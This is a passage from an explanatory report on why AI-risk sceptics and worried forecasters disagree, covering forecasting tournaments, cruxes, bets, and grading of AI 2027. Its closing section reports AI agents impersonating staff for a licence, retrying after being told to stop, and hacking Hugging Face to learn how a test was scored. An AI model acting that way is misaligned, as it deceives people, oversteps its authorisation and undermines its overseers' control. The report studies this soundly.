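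The participants' best cruxes were about as informative as Carla's. For the median concerned participant, their most useful question was about 5% as informative as knowing the final answer, and for the median sceptic it was nearly 10% as informative. Sceptics still could not expect to move far, because someone whose credence is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1% later.

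Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group, such as whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before their release. Participants also forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Even within each group, people disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about a catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought it would show that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. Resolving the long argument about explosive growth might therefore do little to resolve the one about catastrophe.

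### The best crux they found

Value of discrimination measures how much, on average, the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. It is negative if the answer would make them disagree more. The most successful question asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

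The report gives the figures for the median pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Credence in catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

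To work out the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues need a single probability that testers will find these abilities. They take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives 22%. They report that the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 points to 21.48, a reduction of 1.2 points or about 5%. (The 5% comes from their logarithmic measure. Averaging the last two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point.)

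Yael would not expect even this much convergence. Under her own 31.5% probability for the discovery, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because she can't consistently expect her own credence to fall. The expected gap narrows only if Blake's lower probability gets some weight. If they had both given the discovery the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points could not have narrowed at all. This helps explain why two people who agree about the near future struggle to find a near-term crux.

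Answering the question also wouldn't bring Yael and Blake to a middle position. In the more likely case, testers find nothing, Yael becomes somewhat less worried, and Blake hardly changes his mind. If testers did find these abilities, Yael would become more worried and the gap would grow. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, moving from 0.1% to 1%, but put the chance of such a discovery at only 1%. Some concerned participants would find the discovery reassuring, because the testers would have caught the danger in time.

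Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named AI-safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. That would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 6%, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's. It was also the question that would increase disagreement most. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants trusted their peers' reasoning and expected them to change their minds only for good reasons. They doubt that participants were simply planning to follow their peers.

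All these numbers are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on a few, and the extra time could change a forecast a lot. One question asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe after two separate events in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people. The median forecast among concerned participants was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long version. The 17% figure was lower than the group's forecast without any such events. Concerned participants also expected particular new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention.

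### The next thousand years

The groups were closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But many sceptics thought that the remaining tasks and the slow progress of robots would keep people in charge for a long time. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI without deploying it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

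The researchers then asked about a group of severe harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When at least one of these harms first happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
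| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The first three figures in a column need not add up to the last, because each is a separate median.)

The similar totals of 40% and 30% partly hide a disagreement about which harms to expect. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by then. The totals also cover the next thousand years, and nobody has shown that people can forecast anything that far ahead.

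The timing matters for policy because a danger expected in 2300 leaves much more time to prepare than one expected in 2040. Still, many sceptics found their own estimates worrying. One said a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

### What the lack of persuasion means

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humanity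 would die out or that it would survive alongside much smarter machines.

A reader of FRI's summary objected that nobody had shown this to be a general difference in worldview. Showing that would require checking whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making a special exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that the concerned group has to rely on theory because it is predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics can point out that nothing similar has ever happened.

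A third commenter went further and thought that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. The commenter added that superforecasters have far less to lose by admitting a mistake than people who have devoted their careers to AI safety.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the sceptics would have reacted to a sound argument. Suppose a sound argument of this kind would persuade such a group 40% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. If the group is not persuaded, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds, which should lower a 50% credence that the argument is sound to 40%. The sceptics' reaction would be stronger evidence if superforecasters usually accepted sound arguments about unprecedented events, but most evidence of their skill comes from questions that resolve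 within about two years.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an algorithm to analyse the reasoning of leading optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast. It covers existential risk, jobs and social relationships, and looks for the central question in each debate. According to the paper, the disagreement is mostly about what causes what and what will happen, and less about morality. It interprets FRI's results the same way. If that is right, better evidence about AI could in principle reduce the disagreement.

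The analysis describes the arguments without judging whether they are sound, and the guests' public reasons may differ from the ones that persuaded them. Disputes about policy can also still involve moral disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify any restriction to the people it affects is a moral principle, and someone could accept it however high or low they think the risk is.

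### People who are new to the arguments

The participants in FRI's second project had heard many of the arguments before, and people who haven't heard them seem easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

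About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the survey offered only seven ranges of probability and the median moved up by one. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

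| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Among people with little familiarity with the topic, nine changed their answer, and all nine raised it. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for this result. Nine fair coins would all land heads only once in 512 tries, so the changes were very probably not random. But the ratio is not evidence of how dangerous AI is, because a persuasive speaker could have the same effect with bad arguments. The fall among experts is much weaker evidence even of a pattern, since it comes from two people.

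The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether a talk by a sceptic would have moved the same people just as far in the other direction. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and may have felt some pressure to agree with it, although the survey was anonymous. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers' question did not include the assumption that the companies could proceed unimpeded.

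Kestin and Soares note that people's confidence in their estimates also rose, most of all among newcomers. They take this as a sign that people really had updated their beliefs, and they may be right. But newcomers who have heard one speaker's case may also become more confident because they don't yet know the best replies to it.

### Looking for disagreements about the near future

At a July 2025 workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, participants spent two days looking for near-term disagreements between the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps. Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini attended and were surprised when the search failed. That failure led to the joint statement of November 2025. Carlini drafted it from conversations with both sides, and his co-authors edited it until everyone agreed that it represented their views.

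Much of the two sides' agreement concerns strong AGI, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. They expect it probably won't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team only just agrees with that. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all later than the dates they gave when they published their scenario.

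They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore human experts on all the leading companies' standard tests. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

Some of this agreement is compatible with very different forecasts, since two people can agree that an event is possible when one gives it a 10% chance and the other 80%. The statement about strong AGI before 2029 is more informative because it shows which outcome both sides consider more likely. The two sides interpret the same test results differently. Narayanan and Kapoor give high scores little weight and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks some of these tests are important evidence of how soon AI could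 automate AI research.

Their agreement about policy may be more useful, because it doesn't depend on settling those questions. Both sides say that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres without human oversight. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agree that a rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if a company kept it secret, though they disagree about whether recursive self-improvement could lead to superintelligence.

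The statement leaves out some of the harder choices, including whether companies should release powerful models openly, which Narayanan and Kapoor favour with some caution, and whether anyone should stop developing more powerful AI. The two sides also disagree about how much protection other safeguards would provide if AI became far more capable than people but still had the wrong aims. The *AI 2027* team expects those safeguards to fail. Nobody who holds Yudkowsky's view helped write the statement, so readers can learn little from it about how much he would accept.

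A reader asked both sides which observations in the next two or three years would most change their minds. The statement doesn't answer this, but its authors say they are working together on measurements that could show which of their two futures is approaching.

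## What near-term predictions have shown so far

Some older predictions about AI can now be checked. A correct prediction favours one side only if the other side thought that outcome less likely, so several of these results matter less to the long-run dispute than they first appear to.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

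| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

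If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the last column, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that trend would probably have got all four wrong. If the results were completely dependent, together they would favour the experts' view about as strongly as a single result does, by between 2 and 4 to 1.

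Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. This is partly because the experts expected more change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. The experts also predicted a lower price for hydrogen made with renewable electricity than the superforecasters did, and the actual price was higher than either group predicted.

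Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that projected no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Forecasters can score well on such questions by expecting little change, so their scores are weak evidence of who would recognise a real exception, such as a sharp takeoff.

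The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. So neither side can use these scores to claim that better forecasters share its view of the risk. Luck has a large effect on a short record and could hide a weak correlation. If half the variation in people's scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.2.

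The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are much stronger evidence about when AI will become powerful than about whether people will lose control of it. In the institute's second project, sceptics and concerned participants already agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. A sceptic who learns that AI is advancing a few years earlier than expected has less time to prepare, but may not have much reason to raise their forecast of the risk by 2100.

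More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the mathematical olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under rules that included a time limit. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano posted after a discussion in November 2021, gives the terms of their bet, in which they staked credibility rather than money. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano later decided to treat Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.

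Some of Yudkowsky's remarks were about what AI could do by the end of 2025, which would have given him a few more months. Christiano said he hoped to use the stricter wording, in a clarification on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The difference in wording turned out not to matter. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that in July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 points within the contest's 4.5-hour limit, and that the olympiad's own graders certified the result. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, he confirmed that a market on the question should resolve to "yes".

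The likelihood ratio is 16% ÷ 8%, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better model of AI would now put Yudkowsky's chance at 67%.

Even that may be too large a change. One commenter thought neither man had put much effort into the question and suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would raise the reader's 50% only to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update much less than the simple calculation implies. Each man had given his forecast a few hours of thought, and their wider theories of AI were only loosely connected to the numbers.

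Christiano also wrote down in advance how losing would change his other beliefs. His credence in a hard takeoff would rise from about 30% to 50%, and his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. These are substantial updates, with likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 2. He cautioned, however, that a surprise in mathematical proof would be only weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because the area had attracted little investment, and that there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Having these commitments on record is still unusually helpful, because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome.

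Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little new ability. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five problems and missed the sixth. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of those five at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many easier problems. Google's system had already solved an American competition problem that he rated at 30. Epoch AI did see an improvement in reliability, since the systems had one attempt at each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

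This explains why people following AI closely in July 2025 had little reason to be surprised. But the bet was about what people expected more than three years earlier, when even the tournament's experts thought a gold medal unlikely. The easy problems weaken Yudkowsky's win a little. Christiano had warned that an AI might get a lucky set of problems in one of the four contests, and he gave only a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem in any of them. Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for that. By Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem, the one in 2025 was the sixth.

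### Why people can't simply bet on catastrophe

If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on a bet that it would, but someone who expects extinction could ask for payment in advance. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The sceptic pays $100 now, and the worried person promises to pay back a larger sum if they are both alive in ten years. Ignoring interest, the worried person expects to gain if the repayment is below $125, since 80% of $125 is $100. The sceptic expects to gain if it is above $100.10.

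At $112, both should accept. But even $125 after ten years is only 2.3% interest a year. A lender might well charge more than that to cover the risk of not being repaid, so the price they agree on would reflect trust and the need for cash as much as their views about AI. The worried person also benefits only if they spend the money before the end.

A better substitute is an earlier event to which the two sides assign different probabilities. On the same page as the olympiad bet, Christiano offered to bet on his forecast that rapid growth would come well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky would win once there was clearly no time left for four years of such growth, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano found this unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the catastrophe.

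Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely to happen soon, but found no clear disagreement. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano replied that he never expected many programmers to earn that much, and expected nobody to spend $10 trillion on one model until after people had faced the danger of misaligned AI. Both men were trying to find a fair test, but each first had to learn what the other believed.

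Prices in long-term betting markets can also stay wrong because people who could correct them have better uses for their money. One trader thought the market on the olympiad was badly overpriced, but noted that betting against it would tie up money for years.

### Scoring the foom debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky made few formal predictions in their debate about foom, but they made many incidental claims about how AI would develop. In 2023, one reader searched roughly 700 pages of the debate for claims that later events had tested, and concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall.

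| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What had happened by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Almost certainly not | It looked promising | Language models had far surpassed it |
| Which would come first, AI or computer emulations of human brains? | AI | Slightly more likely emulations | AI was much closer |
| Would AI designs converge, so that improvements spread easily? | Improvements would mostly stay inside one project | Designs would become standard and sharing would get easier | Most leading systems used one basic design |
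| Would progress depend on large amounts of computing power? | Mainly on better algorithms | To a large extent | The computing power used in training had grown enormously |

Other readers disputed the last two rows. Developers do share designs and methods, but they mostly train each new model from scratch, and two separately trained language models can't easily combine what they know. One commenter counted this in Yudkowsky's favor. On computing power, Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Some readers argued that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress on the machines they had with today's research papers. That could be true, but anyone who had believed Yudkowsky's estimate would still have been surprised by how much hardware the next fifteen years of progress required.

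Several claims were too vague to score. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 supported his side, because a simple design had learned to do many things, but the reader could not find a clear prediction of this in the debate. Hanson had said that AI would need the accumulated knowledge of human civilisation. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, seem to support him, while AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without studying human games, seems to support Yudkowsky.

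The result about computing power is the most relevant to a sharp takeoff. If powerful AI needs vast amounts of hardware, a small project is much less likely to go from obscurity to world domination in a weekend. This offers little reassurance if the takeoff starts in one of the world's largest data centres, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Hanson can also claim some support for his advice to rely on tested concepts, since he predicted that designs would converge, based on how other technologies had developed. But four scorable claims, chosen in hindsight, are too few to show that his method is better.

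### Grading *AI 2027*

The predictions in *AI 2027* are much easier to check. In February 2026 its team compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. On the quantities the team could measure, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team calculated this figure by grouping its predictions into categories and averaging the categories. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the team didn't want to count so heavily.

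The scenario starts in April 2025 and describes a takeoff from about the start of 2027 to the end of that year. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months before the takeoff would stretch to about 32, so it would start in late 2027. The 33 months until its end would stretch to about 51, so it would finish in mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for that, it estimated a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

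Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. It correctly predicted AI agents that were useful to programmers but too unreliable to catch on as personal assistants. It overestimated the top company's lead, putting it at three to nine months, while the team's own estimate for late 2025 was two months at most. The team also counted Grok's "MechaHitler" outburst as a possible error in the forecast, because the scenario had predicted that such extreme incidents would no longer happen unless a user provoked them.

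The lowest grade, 17% of the predicted pace, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. An outside critic argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. The team replied that the grade was low mainly because the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. By the end of 2025, AI was helping about as much as the team had originally thought it was in April.

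That reply explains the low grade, but the forecast is still about eight months behind on the quantity that drives its takeoff. One bad input can matter more than several good ones. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines was nearly right about spending and the price of computing power. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was closer to 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times better at the first rate and 243 times better at the second.

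Later news fit the scenario better. *AI 2027* had the leading AI company earning at a rate of $55 billion a year during 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a review recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) put Anthropic's rate at $47 billion in May, after several months of extraordinary growth. (Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce AI risk.) By then, members of the *AI 2027* team were saying that revenue had overtaken their predictions.

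The scenario has therefore been fairly accurate about its early months, though it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, whereas the tournament's participants predicted slower progress than occurred. As one critic put it, *AI 2027* contains two stories, one in which AI improves in familiar ways until early 2027 and another in which everything changes at once. The accuracy of the first story is weak evidence for the takeoff in the second, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor also expected much of the first.

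### How the "normal technology" view has done

Narayanan and Kapoor's side is harder to grade because it made fewer dated predictions. Some of those predictions are in the joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, so their outcomes can show whether both teams were wrong, but not which team was right.

Lifland and colleagues wrote that most existing benchmarks "will likely saturate soon", meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. More specifically, they said it was "possible" that this would happen by 2027 or 2028 on every test in the reports that accompanied GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. This second claim is hard to prove wrong, since something can be possible and not happen.

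The results for 2026 fit the firmer claim. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was one of the tests they named, and METR has used it to measure the length of tasks AI can complete. Wiblin reports that by July the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, often completing work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. On GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, human graders judged that the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. In the latest results, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The two results aren't quite comparable because the graders changed.

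The joint statement also said that AI might still fail at ordinary tasks at the end of 2029, even if it achieved high scores. By mid-2026, both the high scores and the everyday failures had occurred. METR reports the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, the model always succeeds on a third of tasks of that length, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle third, so an employer would still need people for the tasks the model never completes.

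Longer and messier jobs show the gap more clearly. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, while the test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. A company called Andon Labs also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired staff, arranged the electricity and got the café running, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. (Most new cafés run by people fail too, as Wiblin points out.)

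Both camps accept that this gap exists, so the most useful evidence would show whether it is shrinking. Wiblin says nobody has a way to measure this, because there is no common scale for comparing progress in solving mathematics problems with progress in running a shop.

Evidence may already contradict the statement's prediction that in early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science". In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a widely believed conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was not specialized for mathematics and used no mathematical software. Whether this refutes the prediction depends on whether mathematics counts as science, and on whether an AI works independently if people choose the problem. The statement doesn't define "science" or "independently". AI is unlikely to lose this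 ability by 2029, so the prediction can now be right only if at least one of those terms is read narrowly.

The tournament partly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either. So trained people working alone still fall short of the best possible accuracy, and simple tools and teamwork close much of that gap, which fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about teams with simple tools. But the tournament did not compare people with AI. A full test would give an AI and a trained team the same data and simple tools, and ask both about the geopolitical events the prediction names.

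Their prediction about persuasion is just as specific, since it covers only getting people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which AI raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would show that AI is very persuasive, but it wouldn't test this prediction, because many people are glad to have given. Researchers would have to measure whether AI can get people to do things they have good reason to refuse, which is hard to study ethically.

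Revenue is the strongest evidence against the "normal technology" side, which expects AI to spread slowly. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an annual rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, probably faster than any industry of that size ever has. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that programmers adopt new software quickly and that their argument was mostly about hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions. Still, these figures should have been more surprising to someone who expected slow adoption than to someone who expected *AI 2027* to be roughly right.

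### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor said that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, and the takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on it. Most of the public evidence about recursive self-improvement comes from AI companies.

According to Wiblin, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company adopted, and that each employee was producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. It also reported that Claude succeeded at about 75% of hard, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months before.

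But writing code is only part of research. Suppose it used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long. Research then takes 56% as long as before, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if code could be written instantly, research would only go twice as fast, unless the extra code also made the rest of the work easier.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose what to study, using AI models to judge which direction was better. Claude suggested a better direction in 64% of cases where researchers thought they had gone in the wrong direction, and in 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. If a quarter of all decisions were mistakes, Claude would improve on the researcher's choice about 31% of the time.

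If AI were already contributing heavily to its own development, progress should speed up and stay fast. It seemed to speed up briefly in 2026, when a model called Mythos brought six months of progress in three, according to Anthropic's internal index of ability. Progress then returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin thinks the jump probably came from training a much larger model than before. Two data points a couple of months apart can't settle this, but they don't show a lasting doubling of the pace.

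In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They found that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the fourfold increase needed.

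The true figure could be below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But it seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They call the uncertainty in both the data and the model vast. Even below the threshold, progress can speed up if companies keep adding chips and people, as they have been doing. So faster progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that AI has started to drive its own improvement.

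AI benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. For better evidence, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time, how company spending on computing power compares with spending on people, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. It also recommends recording errors that people missed and occasions when AI systems subverted their instructions. Companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

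Those records would show whether people can still supervise research as AI does more of it. Evidence about speed alone can't show this, because a company could automate most of its research slowly and still lose track of what its systems were doing, or do it quickly and keep good control.

### Unauthorised behaviour by AI agents

The sceptics of sharp-takeoff arguments asked for evidence from present systems, and some appeared in 2026. The AI that ran the Stockholm café posed as an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence. When its operators told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test they were taking would be scored.

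The best crux in FRI's second project was whether testers would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Breaking into another company's computers could be a step towards that, but it doesn't show that an AI can do all three.

Barnett and colleagues said that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, people should be catching AIs plotting against humanity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real harm while trying to find out how a test was scored, an aim nobody had approved. The attack makes the everyday friendliness of chatbots less reassuring, but the agents' aim was much less extreme than killing everyone.

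The attack is stronger evidence about whether AI is easy to make safe than about whether its aims are alien. In an earlier example, someone ended up with a credence of 12% that it is easy to make AIs nice, 73% that AIs have human-like drives and 15% that they have alien ones. Suppose an incident like this had a 5% chance under the first theory and a 40% chance under each of the other two, since people also cheat on tests. The three credences would become about 2%, 82% and 17%. The first theory would have lost most of its support, while human-like drives would still be about five times as likely as alien ones.

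Narayanan and Kapoor's main crux was recursive self-improvement, and the incidents don't bear on it directly. They had already agreed in the joint statement that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. An agent that ignores its instructions supports that advice, which they can accept without expecting superintelligence.

The incidents are also evidence against a view held by some of the people who are most worried, a version of the "before and after" argument in which weaker systems give no warning. These agents misbehaved while people could still catch them. They may have been too unsophisticated to hide their misbehavior, and more capable ones might hide it better, but anyone who was confident that AI would give no warning should now be less confident.
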